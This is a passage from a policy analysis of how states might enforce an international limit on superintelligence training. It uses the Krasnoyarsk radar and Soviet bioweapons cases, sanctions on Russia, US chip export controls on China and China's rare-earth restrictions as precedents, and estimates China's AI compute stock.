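Washington refused to make concessions over the radar. In August 1988 the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that no START agreement was possible while the radar existed, and that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. It added that the United States might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty. This was close to the kind of punishment Iklé had in mind. Without the treaty, the United States could build the defences that Moscow feared, and it could probably outspend Moscow on them.

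The two governments also looked for a way to spare Moscow some embarrassment. The Soviets proposed turning the station into an international space centre. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum to Shultz, Nitze and Timbie insisted that the two antennas and their buildings be removed. But they were willing to leave the power supply and other support structures, and to add a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty.

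American officials disagreed about whether to carry out their threat. Some argued it was too late to call the radar a material breach, since the United States had known about it for years and the Soviets said they had stopped work. Reagan left office in January 1989 without making the declaration. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote in his diary two days before the end of his term that there was no time left to do it.

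That September Gorbachev gave way and wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, confirmed this to Secretary of State James Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, which was hard to believe because he had signed the memorandum of November 1987 himself. Demolition began in May 1990, and Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991.

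### Pressure or Gorbachev's own aims

The Soviet documents suggest the pressure mattered. Soviet leaders were discussing what they could get in exchange for the radar two years before they gave it up. They first wanted a ten-year promise and eventually settled for nothing, while the American demand stayed the same. In 1988 a Soviet official privately told an American that Moscow might have to destroy the radar to avoid damaging relations. When demolition started, officials in both countries said it was meant to clear the way for START, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

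But the radar was one of Gorbachev's many concessions, and not the largest. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that at Jackson Hole the Soviets also dropped their demand that START depend on limits to American missile defences. American officials seemed surprised by how much they had been offered, and when reporters asked about Gorbachev's motives, several officials said, "Ask the Soviets." Krepon thinks Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty reducing strategic forces. Linkage could therefore work on him when it had not worked on the Soviet leaders of 1983.

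The United States also applied the linkage selectively. In December 1987, while the radar was still standing, Reagan signed a different treaty with Gorbachev that eliminated a class of shorter-range missiles. Washington was withholding one agreement that both countries wanted, and it might not have been able to withhold it indefinitely.

Pressure probably explains why the Soviets tore the radar down instead of turning it into a space centre. The pressure worked because Gorbachev already wanted START and could give up the radar without putting his country in serious danger. The loss was still real, since Russia did not announce that it had closed all the gaps in its early-warning coverage until new radars started operating in December 2016. One of them is at Yeniseysk, in the same region as the demolished station. The location was legal by then because the United States had withdrawn from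 the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### The germ weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. By the time the convention came into force in 1975, Moscow was building Biopreparat, a research organisation that pretended to do civilian work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest germ weapons programme in history.

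Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that Biopreparat and three ministries had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities between them, as well as a large military testing site (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The Federation of American Scientists put the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000 people, in a smaller number of laboratories. Soviet scientists altered plague and other diseases to resist Western antibiotics. By 1987 Biopreparat could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week in wartime, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

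Other governments had one strong clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it, and many experts did not believe it. As late as September 1988, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited". The United States had damaged its credibility by also accusing the Soviets of using toxins in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, a claim that many of its allies rejected.

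In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the secret programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave American officials their first comprehensive account of it.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to trace what happened after the first defection. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Baker raised the matter with Shevardnadze on a car journey a few days later, and Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev in June. The Soviet leadership decided to keep lying, and in August Shevardnadze used talking points drafted by a group of officials to tell Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts visited some of the sites in January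 1991 and left more suspicious.

It was only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, that Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme and ordered its end. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a process for visiting one another's biological sites. Visits to civilian sites followed in 1993 and 1994, including some by Russian experts to American and British sites. The three governments failed to agree on access to military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, wrote in 2012 that Russia had still not opened its military facilities. They also say that officials did not obey Yeltsin's order.

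The American government believes the violation continues. Its compliance report of April 2025 found that Russia has an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, according to The Washington Times (2025). The American government made a similar charge in 2005, citing Russia's reluctance to share information and the influential jobs still held by former Soviet germ weapons officials. Russia denies the charge. The public evidence is thin and will probably stay thin as long as the military laboratories are closed to outsiders.

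### A complaint that the accused could veto

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may then order an investigation. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself, as Russia could today. The United States and Britain instead took their evidence to Moscow privately. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* points out that even in 2021, when the State Department again accused Russia of a violation, the United States did not formally raise the matter under the convention.

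Only Russia has ever used the complaint procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, but even with nine it would have failed, because the accused country and two of its allies could veto it.

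### Why only the radar came down

Gorbachev's wish for openness cannot fully explain the difference between the two cases, because some of the same officials who gave up the radar lied about the germ weapons programme. Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation in the same month that Pasechnik defected. At least three of the six officials who signed the 1987 memorandum about the radar, including Shevardnadze and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, were involved in concealing the germ weapons programme in 1990.

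The radar was much easier to see than the germ weapons programme. It was about 30 storeys high, and American satellites could watch Soviet workers take it apart. Germ weapons research happens indoors, with equipment that can also make vaccines, so Moscow could deny everything, or admit a little and hide the rest. Confessing fully to the germ weapons programme would also have been far more damaging than admitting to one badly placed building, because it would have exposed a secret industry and shown that nearly two decades of Soviet promises were false.

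The germ weapons programme was also worth more to Moscow than the radar. The radar was unfinished and was meant to fill a gap in a warning network that otherwise worked. The germ weapons programme had a large workforce and powerful defenders in the military. In January 1990, Yazov objected even to a modest exchange of information with the Americans.

The United States also pushed less hard over germ weapons. It signed START in July 1991 with the matter unresolved, well over a year after learning of Pasechnik's revelations. Bush had not mentioned them when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Germany's future was undecided and Gorbachev's position at home was weakening, and Washington probably did not want to risk its wider relationship with him. Iklé had predicted this kind of restraint in 1961. The Americans also could not credibly threaten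 to respond in kind, because they had given up germ weapons in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, were not going to rebuild an arsenal they saw little use for.

Roberts found few cases in which a violating country returned to compliance without a change of regime. The germ weapons programme fits that pattern, at least as far as the 1992 admission goes. The radar is an exception, which makes it the more hopeful precedent for enforcing an AI limit against a great power.

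The radar is still an imperfect precedent for an open violation of an AI limit, because Moscow denied for years that it had violated either treaty. As with the radar, nobody could dispute the evidence of an open violation, and the other states could say exactly which site had to shut down and then check that it had. But a government that had announced its violation would have no denial to maintain, so the embarrassment that slowly wore down the Soviet position would have little effect on it. The other states would have to rely on linkage, withholding something the violator wanted more than the forbidden AI system. Gorbachev wanted START more than a half-built radar, but it is hard to think of a treaty or a trade deal that a government would want more than superintelligence if it expected superintelligence to decide its survival.

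The radar dispute was also very slow. Six years passed between the satellite's discovery of the radar and the Soviet admission, and Washington could wait because the radar was not working. A forbidden training run might take only months. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had restricted large radars partly because they take so long to build, and an AI agreement could likewise ban the construction of very large data centres as well as the training itself. More than four years after finding the radar, American officials were still arguing over whether it was a material breach. A War on the Rocks proposal for monitoring AI chips would save time by having the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

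## Sanctions on Russia and chip controls on China

Washington got Moscow to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar by withholding a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. In the two largest recent attempts to coerce a nuclear-armed great power without force, governments withheld money and technology. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has faced some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed on a large economy. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and these controls are the closest thing to a test of how a cut-off would work against a state that broke an AI limit.

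### Why Western governments did not fight Russia

Before the invasion, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine, saying the United States had no treaty obligation to defend it. In March 2022 he added that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. When Ukraine asked for a no-fly zone, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that NATO pilots would have to shoot down Russian aircraft to enforce one, and that this could end in a full war in Europe.

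Sanctions looked much safer. Three days into the invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert, citing the West's economic measures as one reason. Western governments kept adding sanctions for years anyway.

The G7 and EU began by freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half of the total. About €210 billion of this is in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. The G7 countries lent Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen money. In December 2025 EU leaders considered lending Ukraine the reserves themselves, but Belgium feared that it might one day have to repay Russia, so the leaders chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

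The same governments banned exports of semiconductors, machine tools and aircraft parts to Russia, and Washington extended its ban to many foreign goods made with American technology. They were slower to restrict oil because they feared that losing Russian supply would make prices jump. In December 2022 the EU stopped buying Russian crude shipped by sea, and the G7 barred Western firms from shipping or insuring Russian oil for other buyers if it sold for more than $60 a barrel. The United States did not sanction Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, until October 2025.

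### What the sanctions achieved

The aim of sanctions can be to change a government's decision, make it more expensive, or take away the means of carrying it out. The sanctions on Russia achieved some of these aims much better than others.

Sanctions failed to change Russia's decision to invade Ukraine. American officials had described the threat of sanctions as a deterrent before the invasion, but a month into the war Biden said that sanctions never deter. At the end of 2025, after nearly four years, Russia was still fighting and still demanding Ukrainian territory that it had not managed to capture. This is roughly what Iklé expected in 1960 of sanctions against an adventurous government.

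The sanctions made the war more expensive, though by less than many people predicted. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by a little over 1 per cent, then grew by more than 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth fell to about 1 per cent in 2025, after the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21 per cent to control inflation. The state's oil and gas revenue dropped by about a quarter that year. Lower world oil prices and a stronger rouble explain part of that drop, and much of the inflation came from military spending, which SIPRI put at 7.1 per cent of GDP in 2024. Sanctions therefore caused only some of the damage, and Russia could bear all of it.

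The effect of sanctions on Russia's ability to fight is harder to judge. In April 2025 General Christopher Cavoli, the commander of American forces in Europe, told the Senate that Russia would produce about 1,500 tanks and 200 Iskander missiles that year, along with 250,000 artillery shells a month. Many of the tanks were old ones Russia had repaired, but it could not have kept up this output without being able to get parts.

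Russia got the parts through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, who bought Western components and resold them, often through companies only a few months old. The Kyiv School of Economics found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses were only about 10 per cent lower in 2023 than before the sanctions. By then China supplied roughly 90 per cent of the goods that the G7 most wanted to keep from Russia, according to Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment. To sell its oil, Russia similarly used a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers whose owners are hard to trace. By the end of 2025 the EU had blacklisted almost 600 of these ships.

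But the 10 per cent figure measures the value of the goods, and Russia was paying more for each one. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for everyone else. The quantity of goods reaching Russia must therefore have fallen by more than their value did. Export bans seem to have sharply raised costs for Russia's weapons industry, but the government was at war and willing to pay them.

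A ban on AI chips should be much easier to enforce than a ban on the chips in Russian missiles. Many of the missile chips are ordinary ones that cost a few dollars and also go into cars and washing machines, while AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a handful of companies can make them.

### How an AI chip is made

American companies, usually Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the processor by printing billions of tiny switches called transistors onto a silicon wafer. To print the smallest transistors, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which draw patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

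A processor is little use for AI without fast memory next to it. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips on top of each other so that data can move in and out quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for it. The last step, called advanced packaging, mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side and wires them together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats TSMC's wafers, TSMC's packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three critical components.

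The companies are all in the United States or in countries that depend on it for their security, so Washington can interfere at almost every step of production. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement described earlier, argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware. But if China were the violator, the coalition would face a country that is trying to replace every part of the supply chain.

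China has made the most progress in chip design. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. SMIC, China's counterpart to TSMC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area because it has to use older lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Memory is the tightest constraint for now, and China's leading producer, CXMT, only recently began mass-producing high-bandwidth memory.

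### From the first controls to the H20

US chip controls are intended only to limit China's capabilities. Unlike the sanctions on Russia, they are not tied to any demand. China has not broken an agreement, and it cannot get the controls lifted by complying with one.

The October 2022 rule banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned models but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its best chip of the time but high memory bandwidth, making it poor for training models but very good for running them.

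Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, estimates how many Nvidia chips China bought legally under each set of rules. The last column converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic performance.

| Period | Main chips on sale to China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
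| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

China bought more computing power after each tightening of the chip controls than before. It would presumably have bought much more without them, since demand for AI chips grew very rapidly over these years. But buyers who cannot get the best chips can buy more of the second best, as long as someone is allowed to sell them.

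Chinese firms also had a lot of warning before the controls took effect. In the last months of 2024, before a ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory to China began, they bought about 13 million stacks of it. Huawei also got around $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company. Much of Huawei's production in 2025 used these stockpiles.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

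In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to regulate AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Biden rule, and allowed H20 sales again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said allowing the sales was necessary to get China to resume exporting rare-earth materials, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers, according to IFP, an American think tank.

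More concessions followed that autumn. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) postponed until November 2026 a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on Washington's lists. In December President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such exports with case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists the licence conditions, which include limiting shipments to China to half of the equivalent shipments to American customers and requiring buyers to prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely.

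Hardly any chips were delivered for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. This time Beijing was part of the reason, because it required its own import licences. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Even then, the two companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China.

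Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The day before, the Commerce Department had moved to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also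 requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies have 90 days to get the licences.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia can legally sell the H200 to China with a licence but is not doing so, and the rental market is closing. American policy has changed direction at least four times in two years. An enforcer of an AI limit would need a much steadier policy and would have to keep chip sales out of its trade negotiations, where they have so far been among the first items raised.

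### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China at about 10 per cent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, against 72 per cent for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only large installations, gave China 15 per cent and the United States 75.

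Zakaria's count is the most useful for thinking about a cut-off, because it separates the sources. He estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

The true total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, his colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for what they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, though Corvino admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

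Smuggling is the part of the chip controls that would matter most to an enforcer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because undetected smuggling is hard to estimate, and Epoch AI's assumptions about the share detected run from 10 to 80 per cent. The known cases include a college student with six chips and employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. Customs records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Reselling the chips is not a crime in China, so smugglers only have to hide what they do outside the country.

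These quantities are large for China but only about 3 per cent of the global stock. Legal production outside China is growing much faster. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. If Huawei were limited to Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about one million a year in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

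Chinese models are much closer to American ones than China's tenfold disadvantage in hardware would suggest. They trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average between 2023 and January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. One reason is that training a leading model takes only a small part of the world's chips. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models.

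### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics say the controls have helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, Nvidia, from the Chinese market. James thinks Nvidia's H200 came too late to win that market back from domestic chips. SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese engineers have also found ways to get more out of weaker hardware. Each Chinese developer that moves to Huawei's chips helps find faults in Huawei's software, which is still years behind Nvidia's. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

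Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips, so more customers would not help it much. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites this shortage to argue that the controls should stay. Epoch AI also concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive without stopping it. Even DeepSeek's order partly supports this view, because the company plans to use the chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei hardware, with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia.

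Supporters of the controls seem to be right about the next few years. Huawei has enough buyers but is short of memory and modern lithography, and the controls cause both shortages. The critics have a better case about the 2030s, because the controls gave Beijing a strong reason to pay for a complete domestic industry. CXMT is expected to devote about twenty times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it did at the end of 2025. But lifting the controls might not remove Beijing's reason to build that industry. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted both, which suggests that it had already decided not to depend on American chips.

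### How long a full cut-off would take to matter

Suppose that in January 2027 China openly begins a forbidden training run, and every other country stops supplying it with chips, memory and computing services. Published estimates allow a rough calculation of how long the cut-off would take to hinder the run.

Zakaria's figures imply that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were physically in China when he made his count. Huawei's production in 2026 would bring that to about 2.7 million. (This leaves out worn-out chips, which would lower the total, and a year of smuggling, H200s and other Chinese brands, which would raise it.) The cut-off would almost immediately end China's access to the million or so it rents abroad. It would also limit Huawei to Chinese memory. At the 2026 rate, that means 240,000 chips a year with high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 with a slower kind, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents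 in total. If a tenth of all chips fail each year, which is about the rate at which Meta's chips developed faults during a large training run in 2024, China would lose 270,000 in the first year. That is fewer than Huawei would make, so the stock in China would continue to grow.

The forbidden run can be compared with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. This section assumes that the run would occupy all of Colossus 2 for three months, and that the Chinese government could seize half of the country's chips without crippling everything else that depends on them.

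The table shows how many months the run would take. The last column is for a run that uses 4.1 times as much computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 4.1 as the average yearly growth factor for training computation since 2010.

| Chips China can use | Starting at the cut-off | Starting a year later | A year later, if the run has grown 4.1 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of all its chips, with Huawei still producing | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10 |
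| Half of all its chips, with no new ones | 2.7 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Half of its foreign chips only, with no new ones | 7.9 | 8.8 | 36 |

The cut-off barely affects how long a run of fixed size takes. With Huawei still producing, the run gets slightly faster over time. If Huawei produced nothing, half of China's chips would amount to less than Colossus 2 after about 13 months, and even then the run would take only a little longer. The bottom row assumes that Huawei's chips are no good for training, as DeepSeek found. That makes the run almost three times slower, but because of the years of controls before the cut-off. The cut-off itself adds less than a month over the first year.

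China would find it harder to keep up with a growing frontier. If the largest training runs elsewhere kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, China could no longer match them in a three-month run using half its chips after about one month of the cut-off, or using all its chips after about seven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of new chips growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the largest runs grew at that rate instead, those periods would be about two months and a year. China would probably fall behind on this measure even without a cut-off, so the cut-off would account for only part of the gap.

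The analysis above overstates what China could do with its chips, because they are of many kinds and spread across many sites, and splitting a training run between distant sites is difficult. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would need almost four years to do the run. To finish sooner, the government would have to move hundreds of thousands of chips into a few large buildings with enough electricity, which could easily take longer than the training itself. Other countries would probably notice the move.

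Chip controls have kept China behind because American companies install many times more computing power each year than China can buy, smuggle or make. China's stock of chips keeps rising, but its share of the total stays small. Under an AI limit that most countries obeyed, nobody else would be training larger models, so a violator would not fall behind. It would only need enough chips for one forbidden training run, and better algorithms would reduce that number each year. Export controls cannot remove chips that are already in the violator's data centres. To stop the run by withholding chips alone, other states would have had to keep the violator's stock small for years before it decided to break the limit.

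## What could restrain the United States

Other countries would find it harder to cut off the United States than China. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the American government controls much of the technology, finance and military protection that a coalition would use against anyone else. The forbidden run imagined for China, three months on about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could start now in Tennessee on existing chips. Outsiders would therefore have to change the American government's mind, or Americans would have to stop the run themselves.

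### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China showed that it could hurt American industry within weeks by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of the heavier ones help magnets keep their strength when hot. According to *The Consequences of China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China processed 99 per cent of the world's heavy rare earths until 2023, and the only competing refinery, in Vietnam, then shut.

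On 4 April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. It also barred exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, nearly all in defence or aerospace. The United States had no plant for separating heavy rare earths. CSIS notes that an F-35 fighter contains more than 900 pounds of rare earths and a Virginia-class submarine about 9,200.

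Carmakers were the first to run short of rare earths. Ford stopped making the Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift. By June China had approved only about a quarter of the licence applications, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Chinese magnet exports in May were 73.4 per cent lower than a year earlier.

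The two governments had agreed a tariff truce on 11 May, but Trump accused China of withholding the licences. The United States retaliated by announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas and by telling American companies to stop selling chip-design software to China. On 11 June, negotiators in London agreed a new deal in which China promised to resume shipments and the United States agreed to keep admitting the students.

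China went much further on 9 October. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and chipmaking materials, even ones made outside China, if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the value. The ministry would normally refuse licences for military users, and would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. US export controls already had a similar reach. Trump threatened China with a further 100 per cent tariff.

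Three weeks later Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both sides retreated. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised general licences for American users, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States took ten percentage points off its tariffs and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. It also suspended its new rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, which according to Global Trade Alert would have added thousands of Chinese groups to the blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by the research firm Kharon, said Washington had suspended the rule "in return for" China's pause on rare earths.

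China suspended the October notice before its rules on foreign-made goods took effect, so it never tested them. It kept the April licences. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reported that China's magnet shipments to the United States in the first months of 2026 were 20 per cent below their 2022–24 average. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* pointed out that the White House had said in 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls, but dropped that phrase after a second summit in May 2026.

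On 9 November 2026, with the truce about to run out, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of expanded end-user controls for affiliates to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that a ban on sending certain Chinese goods to the American military remains in force.

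China's leverage will shrink as other countries build refineries, and the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argues that every month of truce helps them do so. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) points out that China also depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths. But a complete supply chain from mine to magnet takes 10 to 15 years to build, according to the Australian university UTS (2025), so China could probably restrict supplies again for the rest of this decade.

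### From tariffs to a training run

China's rare-earth pressure worked fast. China got a deal about ten weeks after the April controls and another about three weeks after the October notice, whereas the Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years. A training run that lasted several months would leave time for similar pressure to work.

But Washington mostly gave up measures it had only recently imposed. The tariffs, the shipping measures and the affiliates rule all dated from 2025, as did the ban on H20 sales, which Lutnick said Washington had also traded for rare earths. Each of these measures restricted China, and none affected what American companies could build at home. The H200 offer that December did loosen older controls, but China then restricted purchases of the chip, which suggests it had not been pressuring Washington to sell it.

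Getting the United States to give up a national AI project in negotiations would be much harder. A rare-earth embargo would have to work through the economic damage it caused outside the AI industry. The government could direct scarce magnets to weapons makers before carmakers. If it thought the country's future depended on superintelligence, it might consider a year of idle car factories a minor loss, and Russia has accepted greater losses for parts of Ukraine.

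If the president cared less about the training run, pressure from carmakers might change the decision. They employ many voters, who would ask why their plants had closed so that an AI company could train a bigger model. The threat would also work better before the government announced the run, while it could still drop the idea quietly.

### The countries that make the chips

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could hurt the AI industry more directly by withholding lithography machines, processors and memory. If all three stopped supplying the United States, its stock of AI chips would almost stop growing. TSMC has factories in Arizona and Micron makes memory, but both need machines and spare parts from the Dutch company ASML.

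As with China, a cut-off would come too late to stop a run that was ready to start. It would matter more if superintelligence needed several more years of ever larger runs, because American developers have been relying on millions of new chips a year. The United States could still try to build the missing machines itself, though ASML took decades to develop them.

The supplier countries also depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan buys most of its weapons there and hopes for American help if China invades. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and has a nuclear-armed neighbour. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. Even without threatening to withdraw troops, Washington could answer a chip embargo with tariffs, financial sanctions or an export ban of its own.

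Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that middle powers have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if advanced AI had already damaged them badly enough. He also doubts a gentler form of pressure, the European Union's power to set conditions for selling AI in its market. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and Leicht expects any American developer that finds the rules too annoying to ask the US government to intervene.

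### A coalition of middle powers

In 2025 Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, proposed that middle powers act together to prevent superintelligence. Middle powers here are countries that have some economic or military weight but cannot win an AI race themselves. They would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It would come into force once its members had 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population.

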